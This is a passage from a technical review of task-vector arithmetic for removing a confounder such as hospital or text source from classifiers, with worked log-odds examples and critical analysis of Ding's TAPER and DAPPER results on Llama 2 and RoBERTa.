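Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that looks a lot like a confounding problem. They coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a vision transformer to tell odd from even. In the first dataset, 95% of the odd digits were red and 95% of the even ones green. The second dataset had the same task, but colour was either unrelated to the answer, linked to it in the same way (90%), or linked in reverse (95%). For each pair, they searched for the λ that gave the widest gap between high accuracy on the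 first dataset and low accuracy on the second. The last column is a calculation from these percentages, giving the two scores of a classifier that uses only colour and answers "odd" for red:

| Colour link in second dataset | Best λ | First dataset | Second dataset | Colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("irrelevant") | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% | 95%, 50% |
| Same ("aligned") | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 95%, 90% |
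| Reversed ("contradictory") | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% | 95%, 5% |

All three models score within a point of the colour-only classifier on both datasets, which strongly suggests that they used the colour and mostly ignored the digit. Li and colleagues count the first and third as successful unlearning, but they are failures for anyone who regards colour as the confounder. The reversed case fails in this sense because the second vector pushes red digits towards "even", so subtracting it pushes them further towards "odd", the answer the first dataset had already taught the model to give.

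In the aligned case, the best λ found by the search was zero, which means subtracting nothing. When Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against λ, accuracy on the two datasets rose and fell together, and no λ lowered it on the second dataset while preserving it on the first.

Addition did reduce the reliance on colour. After adding 1.4 times the vector from the second dataset, which has no colour link, the model scored 91.8% on the first dataset and 88.4% on the second, where colour alone would give 50%. But anyone who has data in which the confounder doesn't predict the label can train on those data directly. Here, a model trained only on the second dataset scored 5.7 points higher on it than the model made by addition.

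A negative λ also helped in their test on a third dataset, where colour matched the answer 90% of the time. The first model, trained on data where colour matched the answer 85% of the time, scored 88.1% on this dataset. Enlarging its vector by a fifth and subtracting 0.6 times a vector trained on data with the link between colour and answer reversed raised accuracy to 91.7%, close to the 92.2% from training on the third dataset directly. The link was stronger in the third dataset than in the first model's training data, so relying more on colour probably helped. If the link had weakened or reversed, subtracting the same vector would have been the wrong correction.

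### When both tasks use the same notes

Weight disentanglement requires each task to have its own inputs, but the diagnosis and the hospital share the same clinical notes. On each note, the definition would require the edited model's output to match both the output with the diagnosis vector alone and the output with the hospital vector alone. In the linear case, the condition for no interference becomes τ_hospital·g(x) = 0 on every note. A hospital vector that met this condition would be perfectly separate from the diagnosis, but subtracting it would not change any predictions.

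A newer theory has the same problem. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace disentanglement to the model's internal features, which they identify with the columns of its weight matrices. If two tasks use different features, their vectors don't interfere under the linear approximation. They acknowledge that real tasks often share features and that the guarantee then fails. But they define a task's features as those that affect the model's output on that task's inputs. By this definition, two tasks with the same inputs and output have the same features, even if symptoms and section headers affect quite different columns.

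What a confounder calls for is separation within each note. A small linear model shows what that would take. Suppose the diagnosis vector changes the output by s + b·h, where s comes from the symptoms, h from the traces of the hospital, and b measures the unwanted reliance. The hospital vector changes it by h + d·s, where d measures how much it picked up from the symptoms. After subtraction, what remains is

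(1 − λd)·s + (b − λ)·h

Setting λ = b removes the hospital and leaves (1 − bd)·s. If d is zero, the symptoms keep their full weight. If b and d are both 0.5, the symptoms lose a quarter of their weight, and if both are 0.8, they lose nearly two thirds. A stronger link between hospital and diagnosis should increase both numbers, because each then becomes a better shortcut to the other. On this account, subtraction removes the most weight from the symptoms when the classifier relies most on the hospital, which is also when subtraction is most needed.

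The damage might still be tolerable. Shrinking s by the same factor for every note leaves the notes' ranking unchanged, so AUPRC would not fall, although the probabilities would become less certain. Harm to the ranking would come from whatever else the hospital vector contains, such as noise from its own training, which has a larger relative effect when s is smaller. Experiments are needed to measure how much of this a real vector contains.

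It is tempting to get a firmer prediction from the theorems of Li and colleagues. At α = 5, with labels and hospitals evenly split, the correlation between diagnosis and hospital is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. That sounds like a pair of aligned tasks, for which they offer no guarantee that subtraction works. But several of their assumptions don't carry over:

- Their ρ compares the patterns that determine the labels, and says nothing about how often the labels coincide. Symptoms and section headers are different words, so their patterns could be nearly at right angles, which would make the tasks irrelevant to each other and subtraction safe.
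- Each of their inputs contains evidence for only one task, plus neutral tokens. A vector trained on such inputs has no chance to pick up the other task's evidence, so d is zero by construction when the patterns are at right angles.
- They want the edited model to fail at task 2, which is no test of whether a diagnostic classifier still relies on the hospital.

The sign of the correlation is also a problem, because the choice of which hospital counts as Z=1 is arbitrary. Swapping the two turns a correlation of 0.67 into −0.67 and an aligned pair of tasks into a contradictory one. If the hospital and the diagnosis are trained on the same output, the swap also roughly reverses the hospital vector. Subtracting it would then increase the reliance on the hospital, as it did with the digits. This result would still meet the criterion in the theorems for contradictory tasks, which only requires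 that the model still performs task 1 and no longer performs task 2.

The theory gives no reason to expect a clean result from subtracting a confounder, though it doesn't prove that subtraction fails. The small linear model gives a reason to expect worse results as the training α moves away from 1. The theory also suggests training the hospital vector on notes with the same positive rate at each hospital, so that symptoms no longer help to identify the hospital. This would leave little data in Ding's invented example, where Hospital A has only 20 positive notes.

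### Training vectors that interfere less

Several later methods try to keep a vector from affecting other tasks' inputs. Yoshida and colleagues do this directly by adding a penalty while training a linearised model on task A. The penalty is proportional to the squared size of τ_A·g(x), which they call τJp, on inputs from the tasks they want to protect. It needs only those inputs, not their labels. Across pairs of image tasks, adding the vectors tended to lose less accuracy when τJp was smaller, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.84 depending on the model.

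Iurada and colleagues' method, TaLoS, doesn't need data from other tasks. It trains only the weights whose gradients are close to zero, typically 1% to 10% of the total, so the product τ·g(x) stays small on any input. This relies on the same weights being unimportant for every task. To check this, they deleted the 10% of weights that mattered least for one task, and accuracy held up on the other tasks too. Training only such weights also keeps the model close to linear, without the extra computation that linearising it requires.

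Both groups tested subtraction with the 95% rule. The table gives the average accuracy left on the task to be forgotten:

| | Before | Ordinary | Linearised | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τJp, smaller CLIP | 47.3% | 24.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| τJp, largest CLIP | 65.1% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| TaLoS, smaller CLIP | 47.7% | 24.0% | 11.2% | 11.0% |
| TaLoS, largest CLIP | 65.5% | 20.6% | 10.9% | 10.7% |
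| TaLoS, small T5 | 55.7% | 43.1% | 44.5% | 39.6% |
| TaLoS, large T5 | 51.7% | 41.5% | 41.4% | 37.2% |

On images, the τJp penalty leaves roughly half as much of the target task after subtraction as linearised fine-tuning does, while TaLoS only matches linearised fine-tuning, with less compute. The penalty's results may slightly overstate how well it works, because Yoshida and colleagues used ImageNet as the control task and designed the penalty to protect it. Results can differ on a second control, as the losses on CIFAR-100 in Park and Cho's tests showed.

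On language tasks, every method that Iurada and colleagues compared left much of the unwanted ability in place. TaLoS did best, but by only about four points. They conclude that forgetting a language task without harming the control is inherently harder than forgetting an image task. Yoshida and colleagues had more success with toxicity in GPT-2 Small. Subtraction with their penalty cut the toxic share of generated texts from 1.3% to 0.4%, compared with 1.1% for ordinary subtraction. The absolute change is small because so few texts were toxic to begin with.

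Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, propose a simpler method. They train only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, because these layers behave more linearly during fine-tuning than the whole model does. When they added eight vectors to the smaller CLIP, accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 76.3% for linearised fine-tuning and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, also training the other main layers and the bias terms still gave 77.8%, so restricting training to attention explains little of the gain. Their main comparisons all test addition, so they only indirectly support using the method for subtraction.

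These methods all aim to keep a vector from affecting the model's behavior on other tasks' inputs, which is of limited use when the tasks share inputs. Applying the τJp penalty to the clinical notes would train the hospital vector to have no effect on the diagnostic output, so subtracting the vector would not change that output. The penalty could still protect other abilities of the model, measured on other texts.

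We would still have to choose λ even with a cleaner vector. Yoshida and colleagues show that if a vector had no effect on other tasks, the best λ for forgetting its own task would be infinitely large, since more subtraction could only help. With a confounder, too much subtraction reverses the reliance, so the best λ is finite even for a perfectly clean vector. In the small linear model, it is λ = b.

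## What does subtracting a confounder do to a prediction?

The example below puts numbers into a model like this one to show what subtraction does to individual notes. It uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. For a classifier with two possible answers, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits.

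The example is an idealisation and makes two assumptions. The first is that the content of a note, such as the symptoms, is independent of the hospital once the diagnosis is known, so patients with the condition have similar symptoms described in their notes at either hospital. The second is that changes to the weights have effects on the logits that simply add up. Under the first assumption, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves a formula for combining the evidence:

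log-odds(Y | content, Z) = log-odds(Y | content) + log-odds(Y | Z) − log-odds(Y)

The last term stops the overall share of positives from counting twice. It is zero when half the notes are positive.

### A worked example

Code the confounder as Z = +1 for Hospital B and Z = −1 for Hospital A. With balanced classes and a training α of 5, the positive rates are 5/6 and 1/6, so the hospital contributes ln 5 = 1.61 to the log-odds at B and −1.61 at A. Writing c for the log-odds from the content, the best possible classifier for the training data computes

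c + 1.61·Z

Now suppose that the hospital vector, when added to a model, adds 4·Z to the same log-odds. (On its own, a value of 4 would mean being 98% sure of the hospital.) Subtracting λ times the vector gives

c + (1.61 − 4λ)·Z

At λ = 1.61/4 = 0.40, the hospital's contribution disappears and only c remains. At λ = 1, the result is c − 2.39·Z, so the classifier relies on the hospital more strongly than it did before the subtraction, but in the opposite direction.

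Take two notes from Hospital B, one from a patient with the condition (c = +1) and one from a patient without it (c = −1). The table gives the log-odds and the predicted probability of the condition:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.40 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive note, c = +1 | 2.61 (93%) | 1.00 (73%) | −1.39 (20%) |
| Negative note, c = −1 | 0.61 (65%) | −1.00 (27%) | −3.39 (3%) |

Without subtraction, the classifier labels the negative note positive because it comes from the hospital with more positives. At λ = 0.40, it labels both notes correctly, though it is less certain about the positive one. At λ = 1, it labels the positive note negative. For Hospital A, the errors are reversed, so the classifier mislabels the positive note without subtraction and the negative note at λ = 1.

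The amount to remove, 1.61, depends only on the training counts. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) uses this to correct the outputs directly, without a task vector. It trains a classifier to predict the label and the confounder together, then subtracts ln[p(y,z)/(p(y)p(z))] from the logits. In the example, this is 0.51 for a positive at Hospital B and −1.10 for a negative there, a difference of 1.61. With task arithmetic, the 4 is also unknown, so people have to search for λ.

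Even the value 1.61 depends on more than α. With Z coded as ±1, the hospital's coefficient is half the logarithm of the odds ratio between the hospitals. The training sets in Ding's experiments had positive rates of 50% at one hospital and 10% at the other. These rates also give an α of 5 (or 0.2 with the hospitals swapped), but the coefficient has a magnitude of only 1.10.

### The best λ depends on the test

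To see what subtraction does to accuracy, suppose that c follows a bell curve centred on +2 for positive notes and −2 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 2. The content alone then gives the right answer 84% of the time. For the classifier trained at α = 5, the formula gives these accuracies:

| | Test α = 5 (no shift) | Test α = 1 | Test α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 90% | 77% | 64% |
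| λ = 0.40 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| λ = 0.80 | 64% | 77% | 90% |
| λ = 1 | 52% | 70% | 89% |

Cancelling the reliance on the confounder lowers the score by six points when there is no shift, and no choice of λ can avoid this loss. Ding's results fit this pattern, since uncorrected models generally did better when the test α matched the training α.

The λ with the highest accuracy at a given test α is (ln α in training − ln α at test time)/4. When the test α is the reciprocal of the training α, this λ is 0.80, twice the value that cancels the reliance. It leaves −1.61·Z, so the classifier relies on the hospital as much as before, but in the opposite direction. Choosing λ by accuracy at the reciprocal α therefore favors subtracting too much.

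Ding defined the "optimal" λ in this way, after trying values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The effect shows in the results for Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on two of three datasets. One contains texts from two mental-health studies, labelled for distorted thinking, and the other contains hate speech from two sources. These are the slopes of AUPRC against log α, with their signs:

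| Dataset | Training α | Before subtraction | At the "optimal" λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted thinking | 0.2 | −0.198 | 0.152 |
| Distorted thinking | 5 | 0.214 | −0.269 |
| Hate speech | 0.2 | −0.095 | 0.121 |
| Hate speech | 5 | 0.171 | −0.175 |

All four slopes changed sign but stayed about as steep, much as the idealised example predicts. The absolute slope alone would make the first row's reversal look like a modest improvement in robustness.

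Ding's other model, RoBERTa, did not follow the prediction. Its slopes kept their signs on all three datasets. RoBERTa is much smaller, with 125 million parameters, and its best λ was roughly 1.2 to 1.4, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for Llama-2, with some variation between datasets. The idealised example is consistent with such differences, because λ has to be smaller when the hospital vector is stronger or the classifier relies less on the hospital. But it doesn't explain why RoBERTa's best λ was too small to reverse the slope. Larger subtractions may have damaged the model's use of the content before they could reverse its reliance on the source.

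A training α of 1 is a useful check. The learned coefficient is then ln 1 = 0, and subtracting the vector can only introduce reliance that wasn't there. On the texts about distorted thinking, subtraction at λ = 1 raised the absolute slope from 0.003 to 0.222 for Llama-2 and from 0.042 to 0.102 for RoBERTa. (Ding elsewhere describes the effect of subtraction at a training α of 1 as insignificant, so the harm may not be this large in general.)

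### Why the sign matters

If the training α is 0.2, Hospital A has the higher positive rate and the classifier learns c − 1.61·Z. Subtracting a vector that predicts Hospital B gives

c − (1.61 + 4λ)·Z

Subtracting the vector at λ = 0.40 doubles the reliance. At λ = 1, the coefficient is −5.61, and accuracy at the reciprocal α falls from 64% to 20%. One remedy is to add the vector instead (λ = −0.40). Another is to train it with the hospitals' labels swapped, so that it adds −4·Z and subtracting it reduces the reliance. Ding's method DAPPER uses the second remedy by always training the vector to predict the source with the higher positive rate.

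This happens because the diagnosis and the hospital share an output. Sheng and colleagues, for example, keep the model's output layer frozen and read the answer from the logits of two label words. If the same two words also stand for the hospitals, and Hospital B shares its word with a positive diagnosis, training the model to recognise Hospital B also raises the logit for a positive diagnosis. If the hospitals' labels are swapped, the same training raises the other logit. If the hospitals had their own pair of words, the vector would mainly change the logits of those words, and its effect on the diagnosis could be positive, negative or close to zero. Sharing the output therefore makes the vector act on the diagnosis, but whether subtraction helps then depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

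Sheng and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign, so the sign of λ determines whether the vector is added or subtracted. In one example, they raise λ from 0 to 0.8 for a classifier trained at α = 0.2. This adds the vector, which is the right direction if the vector predicts Z = 1.

Before developing DAPPER, Ding always trained the vector to predict the same source, which gave it the wrong sign for classifiers trained at α = 0.2. The table compares both signs for Llama-2 at λ = 1. It includes SHAC, a collection of clinical notes from two institutions labelled for substance use, and gives the AUPRC at the reciprocal α:

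| Dataset | No subtraction | Wrong sign | Right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted thinking | 0.573 | 0.414 | 0.629 |
| Hate speech | 0.755 | 0.462 | 0.728 |
| SHAC | 0.959 | 0.540 | 0.568 |

The sign made a large difference on the first two datasets. On SHAC, subtraction did severe damage with either sign, so the sign cannot be the main problem there. RoBERTa is again an exception, because subtraction improved its scores by about 0.03 on each of the three datasets even with the wrong sign. The idealised example gives no reason to expect this improvement.

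### Cancelling is not erasing

At λ = 0.40, the corrected classifier computes c + 1.61·Z − 1.61·Z. The Z terms cancel, so the hospital has no effect on the answer, but the model may still detect the hospital as well as before.

Cancelling the confounder can be enough for robustness to confounding shift. Tan and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning that the prediction for a note would be the same if the note had come from the other hospital. This condition applies only to the output, so the corrected classifier in the example meets it because c doesn't depend on Z, whatever the model's internal activations contain. Researchers use probes on those activations to study whether real models cancel the confounder or erase it.

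Cancelling needs two contributions of equal size, so the wrong λ leaves some reliance on the confounder or reverses it. Reversal would be impossible if the model had lost the information. Further training on data with the old α could also restore the reliance fairly easily, because the model could still detect the hospital. Cancelling would also not stop someone from recovering the hospital from the model's activations.

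Keeping the information can also help. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives an artificial example with one stable feature, which is right 75% of the time everywhere, and one unstable feature, which agrees with the label 95% and 70% of the time in two training sets but only 10% of the time in the test set. A model trained the usual way relied on the unstable feature and scored 9.9% on the test set, while a model restricted to the stable feature scored about 75%. The unstable feature is still useful in the test set, because reversing it gives the right label 90% of the time. The paper's method used the stable feature's predictions as provisional labels to relearn how the unstable feature relates to the label. It reached 89.2% without any true labels from the test set, which would not have been possible if the model had erased the unstable feature.

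Another approach is to prevent the reliance from forming. Because one usually can't remove the bias from an example, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) trains the main model together with a second model that sees only the biased features, and adds their log-probabilities. The second model already supplies the bias, so there is less pressure on the main model to learn it. This relies on the same independence assumption as the worked example, but the main model's weights need no subtraction afterwards.

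### Where the idealisation breaks down

There is some evidence that the contributions of content and confounder are additive in trained networks. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested a classifier on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is the confounder. The logit for a full picture was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports writing the output as c plus a term for Z, at least for images. It doesn't show that subtracting a weight vector would change only the background's term.

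The results on SHAC suggest that subtraction can change much more than a model's reliance on the confounder. If a large subtraction with the right sign only reversed the reliance on an easily recognised source, the AUPRC at the reciprocal α would still be about 0.80 even if the model ignored the notes' content completely, because ranking notes by source alone gives that score. Llama-2 scored 0.568, so the subtraction must have damaged something else, either because large weight changes have nonlinear effects or because the vector encoded more than the hospital. Ding also found that both robustness and worst-case performance collapsed when λ grew large enough.

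The worked example also suggests how much information about the diagnosis a hospital vector might contain. At α = 5, the symptoms in a note with c = +1 should add 0.64 to an ideal hospital classifier's log-odds, on top of the evidence from the headers. Subtracting 0.40 times that amount lowers the content's contribution from 1.00 to 0.74, and the predicted probability from 73% to 68%. The effect levels off for clearer symptoms and never changes the ranking of notes from the same hospital.

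Finally, the right λ varies from note to note. The hospital's contribution to the diagnosis can never exceed 1.61, however obvious the hospital is, but the hospital classifier's own log-odds keep growing as it becomes more certain. If both classifiers were ideal and used only the headers, notes from Hospital B would need these corrections at α = 5:

| Certainty about the hospital | Contribution to diagnosis | Hospital log-odds | λ that cancels | Left over at λ = 0.40 |
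|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.64 | +0.21 |
| 95% | 1.39 | 2.94 | 0.47 | +0.21 |
| 99.9% | 1.60 | 6.91 | 0.23 | −1.16 |

At λ = 0.40, the classifier still relies somewhat on the hospital for notes with ambiguous headers, but this reliance reverses for notes with unmistakable headers. These errors can partly offset each other in the slope, so the hospital may still affect predictions for many notes even when the slope is flat.

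## Does subtracting a confounder from the weights make classifiers more robust?

Ding turned the subtraction into a procedure, TAPER (Task Arithmetic for Provenance Effect Reduction), and tested it on two language models. TAPER needs training texts with known labels and known sources. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the pooled texts to predict the label, then subtract the pretrained weights. This gives τ_label.
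2. Return to the pretrained model, fine-tune it on the same texts to predict the source, and subtract the pretrained weights again. This gives τ_source.
3. Classify new texts with the weights θ_pre + τ_label − λτ_source.

The procedure assumes that τ_label is the sum of a wanted part, which responds to a text's content, and an unwanted part, which responds to its source. It also assumes that step 2 isolates the unwanted part, although a source vector trained on the same texts can pick up their content too. In Ding's training sets with α = 5, for example, one could guess the source correctly for 70% of the texts from the label alone.

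TAPER also doesn't specify which source counts as "positive" in step 2, and Ding always used Z = 1. Ding's other procedure, DAPPER (Dominance-Aligned Polarized Provenance Effect Reduction), trains the model to predict whichever source has the higher positive rate in the training data, which gives the subtraction the right sign. TAPER with Ding's choice is identical to DAPPER when the training α is above 1, but differs from it when α is below 1. At α = 1, both sources have the same positive rate and there is nothing to correct.

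### How Ding tested TAPER and DAPPER

The experiments used three collections of texts, each from two sources. The cognitive distortion set combines texts from a study of auditory hallucinations with texts from a text-message intervention, and the task is to spot distorted thinking. The other two are the SHAC notes on substance use and the hate speech set. From each collection, Ding drew training sets of 800 texts, 400 per source, in three mixtures:

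| | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives among the 400 texts with Z = 0 | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| Positives among the 400 texts with Z = 1 | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| Overall share of positives | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Ding fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights. For Llama 2, which is about 56 times larger, Ding used LoRA on some of the attention matrices and stored the weights at reduced precision. When the two models respond differently to subtraction, the cause could be their size, design or training.

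Ding reports results for three choices of λ. The default is λ = 1. The "optimal" λ is, as before, whichever of the eleven values from 0 to 2 gives the highest AUPRC at the reciprocal α. The estimated λ is the average of the "optimal" values from the other two datasets, so it uses no test results from the dataset being evaluated.

Half the texts in the test sets are positive and half come from each source, which makes the tests a little harsher than you would expect from α. A training set with α = 5 has positive rates of 50% and 10% in the two sources, but a balanced test set with the same α has rates of 83% and 17%. The odds of a positive text differ between the sources by a factor of 9 in training and 25 in the test. The source therefore predicts the label better in the test with the same α than it did in training, and misleads the classifier more in the test with the reciprocal α. In their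 later work on soft prompts, Sheng and colleagues avoid this mismatch by balancing labels and sources in the training sets too.

### Scores at the reciprocal α

With DAPPER, AUPRC at the reciprocal α was:

| Model, dataset | Training α | No subtraction | λ = 1 | Estimated λ | "Optimal" λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, distorted thinking | 0.2 | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| | 5 | 0.544 | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.861 |
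| Llama 2, hate speech | 0.2 | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| | 5 | 0.683 | 0.813 | 0.856 | 0.874 |
| Llama 2, SHAC | 0.2 | 0.959 | 0.568 | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| | 5 | 0.951 | 0.707 | 0.951 | 0.970 |
| RoBERTa, distorted thinking | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.619 |
| | 5 | 0.618 | 0.718 | 0.724 | 0.734 |
| RoBERTa, hate speech | 0.2 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| | 5 | 0.491 | 0.549 | 0.541 | 0.549 |
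| RoBERTa, SHAC | 0.2 | 0.909 | 0.936 | 0.932 | 0.939 |
| | 5 | 0.818 | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.867 |

Ding's margins around these scores reach ±0.075, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

The improvement at the "optimal" λ is less impressive than it looks. The search covers eleven values including λ = 0, which means no subtraction, so its best score can't be lower than the uncorrected model's. The estimated λ is a fairer test, and it does almost as well, raising Llama 2's average over the six rows from 0.744 to 0.870 and RoBERTa's from 0.665 to 0.724. Nearly all of Llama 2's gain comes from distorted thinking and hate speech. On SHAC, the uncorrected model already scores above 0.95, so there is little room for improvement.

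Subtracting at λ = 1 without tuning improves RoBERTa's score in all six rows, by 0.03 to 0.10. Llama 2's score rises in three rows and falls in three, and its average drops to 0.706. Its losses on SHAC are severe, even though the uncorrected classifier hardly relied on the source there. A fixed λ of 1 subtracts the same vector regardless of how much reliance there is to remove.

TAPER is even riskier, because it had the wrong sign for Llama 2 at a training α of 0.2. Since the positive rates of the training data are known, there is no good reason to use TAPER instead of DAPPER.

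### The cost when nothing shifts

Some loss on test data with the training α is to be expected, but Llama 2's losses at the "optimal" λ go far beyond that. The table sets them beside the gains at the reciprocal α:

| Llama 2 | Training α | AUPRC at the training α | AUPRC at the reciprocal α | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted thinking | 0.2 | 0.81 → 0.51 | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
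| | 5 | 0.85 → 0.47 | 0.54 → 0.86 | 0.54 → 0.47 |
| Hate speech | 0.2 | 0.89 → 0.69 | 0.76 → 0.86 | 0.76 → 0.69 |
| | 5 | 0.92 → 0.62 | 0.68 → 0.87 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| SHAC | 0.2 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
| | 5 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.97 |

Averaged over the six rows, AUPRC at the training α fell from 0.91 to 0.71. On distorted thinking and hate speech, the corrected model did worse on data like its training data than on data with the link reversed. The reciprocal α was therefore the worst case only for the uncorrected model. Once the reliance on the source changes direction, the worst case moves to the other end of the range. Worst-case performance fell by 0.06 or 0.07 in all four of these rows (last column).

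The slopes confirm this. Llama 2's average absolute slope was 0.119 before subtraction and 0.121 at the "optimal" λ, so by Ding's own measure, subtraction did not make the model more robust. The exception is SHAC, where the slope shrank from −0.017 to −0.007 after training at α = 0.2, and from 0.021 to 0.002 after training at α = 5, with almost no loss at the training α, though both slopes were already small before subtraction.

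Subtraction may still be able to make Llama 2 more robust. On hate speech, with a training α of 0.2, the "optimal" λ was 0.2, the smallest step in Ding's search. The slope was −0.095 at λ = 0 and 0.121 at λ = 0.2. If it changes roughly linearly between them, it reaches zero near λ = 0.09, which the search skipped. On the same assumption, AUPRC at that λ would be about 0.80 at both the training α and the reciprocal α. The lower of the two was 0.76 at λ = 0 and 0.69 at λ = 0.2. The 0.80 estimate may be too low, because accuracy at the cancelling λ in the previous section's idealised example was better than a straight line would suggest.

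A finer search, with λ chosen by the lower of the two scores, would show whether this is right. Ding's plots are somewhat encouraging because the slope and the score at the reciprocal α both improve at first as λ increases from zero. Beyond some point, one improves only if the other gets worse.

### RoBERTa improves less, but more convincingly

RoBERTa's gains at the reciprocal α are smaller, but they are gains in robustness. After DAPPER at the "optimal" λ, RoBERTa still scored higher at the training α than at the reciprocal α in all six settings, so the reciprocal α remained the harder test. The best result was on distorted thinking with a training α of 5, where AUPRC at the reciprocal α rose from 0.618 to 0.734 and the slope fell from 0.156 to 0.025.

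The result on hate speech with the same training α was much weaker. The slope after correction was still 0.216, and AUPRC at the reciprocal α was only 0.549, not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. (A summary table later in the dissertation has 0.50 for the same setting.)

With a training α of 0.2, the slopes for RoBERTa were:

| | Distorted thinking | Hate speech | SHAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | −0.211 | −0.191 | −0.049 |
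| TAPER | −0.182 | −0.137 | −0.025 |
| DAPPER | −0.135 | −0.075 | −0.019 |

DAPPER has the flattest slope on each dataset, as expected. TAPER also helps, which is odd because it has the wrong sign at this α. If the two procedures' vectors encoded only how to recognise the source, subtracting them would have opposite effects.

The AUPRC scores at λ = 1 give a rough estimate of how much improvement came from what the two vectors share and how much from what distinguishes them. On distorted thinking, DAPPER raised the score at the reciprocal α by 0.039 and TAPER by 0.028. If the effects are additive, the shared part contributed the average of these, 0.034, and the direction of the source contributed half the difference, 0.006. The same calculation gives 0.061 for the shared part and 0.032 for the direction of the source on hate speech, and 0.029 and −0.002 on SHAC. By this estimate, most of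 RoBERTa's improvement at α = 0.2 had little to do with removing knowledge of the source. Both vectors might, for instance, contain the same overfitting to 800 texts, which subtracting either one partly undoes.

That explanation is a guess, and the additive split is crude. One control would be to subtract a random vector of the same size, as Ilharco and colleagues did in their forgetting experiments, or a vector trained on the same texts with meaningless labels. If either improved robustness as much as DAPPER, the improvement would not depend on subtracting the confounder.

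The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Ding reports in the summary that DAPPER raises RoBERTa's average score at the reciprocal α by 26%, but this is relative to a RoBERTa trained for 20 passes through the data, which averaged only 0.57. The uncorrected RoBERTa in the main experiments averaged 0.665, and DAPPER improves on it by about 10%. At the training α, DAPPER seems to raise the score from 0.81 to 0.86 compared with the model trained for 20 passes, but Ding writes that the uncorrected models in the main experiments do better there than the corrected ones. The size of RoBERTa's loss at the training α is therefore unclear from the data.

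Ding also scored the two sources of the cognitive distortion set separately, with the same positive rate in each. The gap between their AUPRC values was smaller after DAPPER at every rate. The idealised example does not predict this, because in it subtraction shifts all texts from a clearly identified source by the same amount and so leaves their ranking unchanged. The edit must therefore have changed how the model ranks texts within a source. That could be an improvement, but the gap could also have shrunk because the model got worse on the source where it had done better.

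### From hospitals to demographic groups

Research on fairness compares groups of people in much the same way, with sex or race in place of the hospital. Two measures are common. For two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, and a classifier f that answers 1 for positive, the demographic parity difference (DPD) is

DPD = |P(f=1 | A=1) − P(f=1 | A=0)|

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups in the share of examples that the classifier labels positive, whatever their true labels. The equalised odds difference (EOD) is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the share of positive examples that the classifier labels correctly and the other in the share of negative examples that it wrongly labels positive.

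Most studies of fairness don't change α between training and test, but EOD still says something about what would happen if they did. Sheng and colleagues define their goal for deconfounding as f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which means that among texts with the same true label, the prediction is unrelated to the confounder. For yes-or-no predictions, this is the same as an EOD of zero. The next table shows why it helps under confounding shift, using invented error rates for two classifiers and assuming that half the notes are positive and half come from each hospital:

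| | Relies on the hospital | Ignores the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True positives found, Hospital B | 95% | 80% |
| True positives found, Hospital A | 65% | 80% |
| False alarms among negatives, Hospital B | 35% | 20% |
| False alarms among negatives, Hospital A | 5% | 20% |
| EOD | 0.30 | 0 |
| Accuracy at α = 5 | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy at α = 0.2 | 70% | 80% |

Changing α changes how many of the positive notes come from each hospital. If the classifier finds 80% of the positives at both hospitals, it finds 80% of them in any mixture. In the other column, the classifier benefits at α = 5 because most positives come from the hospital where it finds nearly all of them, and it loses that benefit when the mixture reverses. The argument requires that each hospital's positive notes look the same before and after the shift, and that its negative notes do too.

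A low DPD does not guarantee this. At α = 5 in this balanced setting, a classifier that made no mistakes would label 83% of the notes from Hospital B positive and 17% of those from Hospital A, giving a DPD of 0.67. It could reach a DPD of zero only by mislabeling some notes.

### Adding a vector for each group

Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, measured DPD and EOD for models built by adding task vectors. They didn't train anything to predict the demographic attribute, and they didn't subtract anything. Instead, they split the training data by group, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group's data to predict the usual label, and added up the resulting vectors:

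θ_new = θ_pre + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_G)

where G is the number of groups. This is a different way to weaken a confounder. Within one group's data the attribute doesn't vary, so a model can't use it to tell positive examples from negative ones. A group's overall positive rate can still influence its vector, however.

The main experiment used Llama 2 to detect hate speech in 6,898 short posts, about half annotated for gender and half for race. The groups vary greatly in size. For example, the "women" group has 2,057 posts and the "trans women" group has 148. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues compared addition with full fine-tuning and LoRA, both trained on all the groups together. They chose the λ with the highest training accuracy, which was 0.8 for gender and 0.5 for race.

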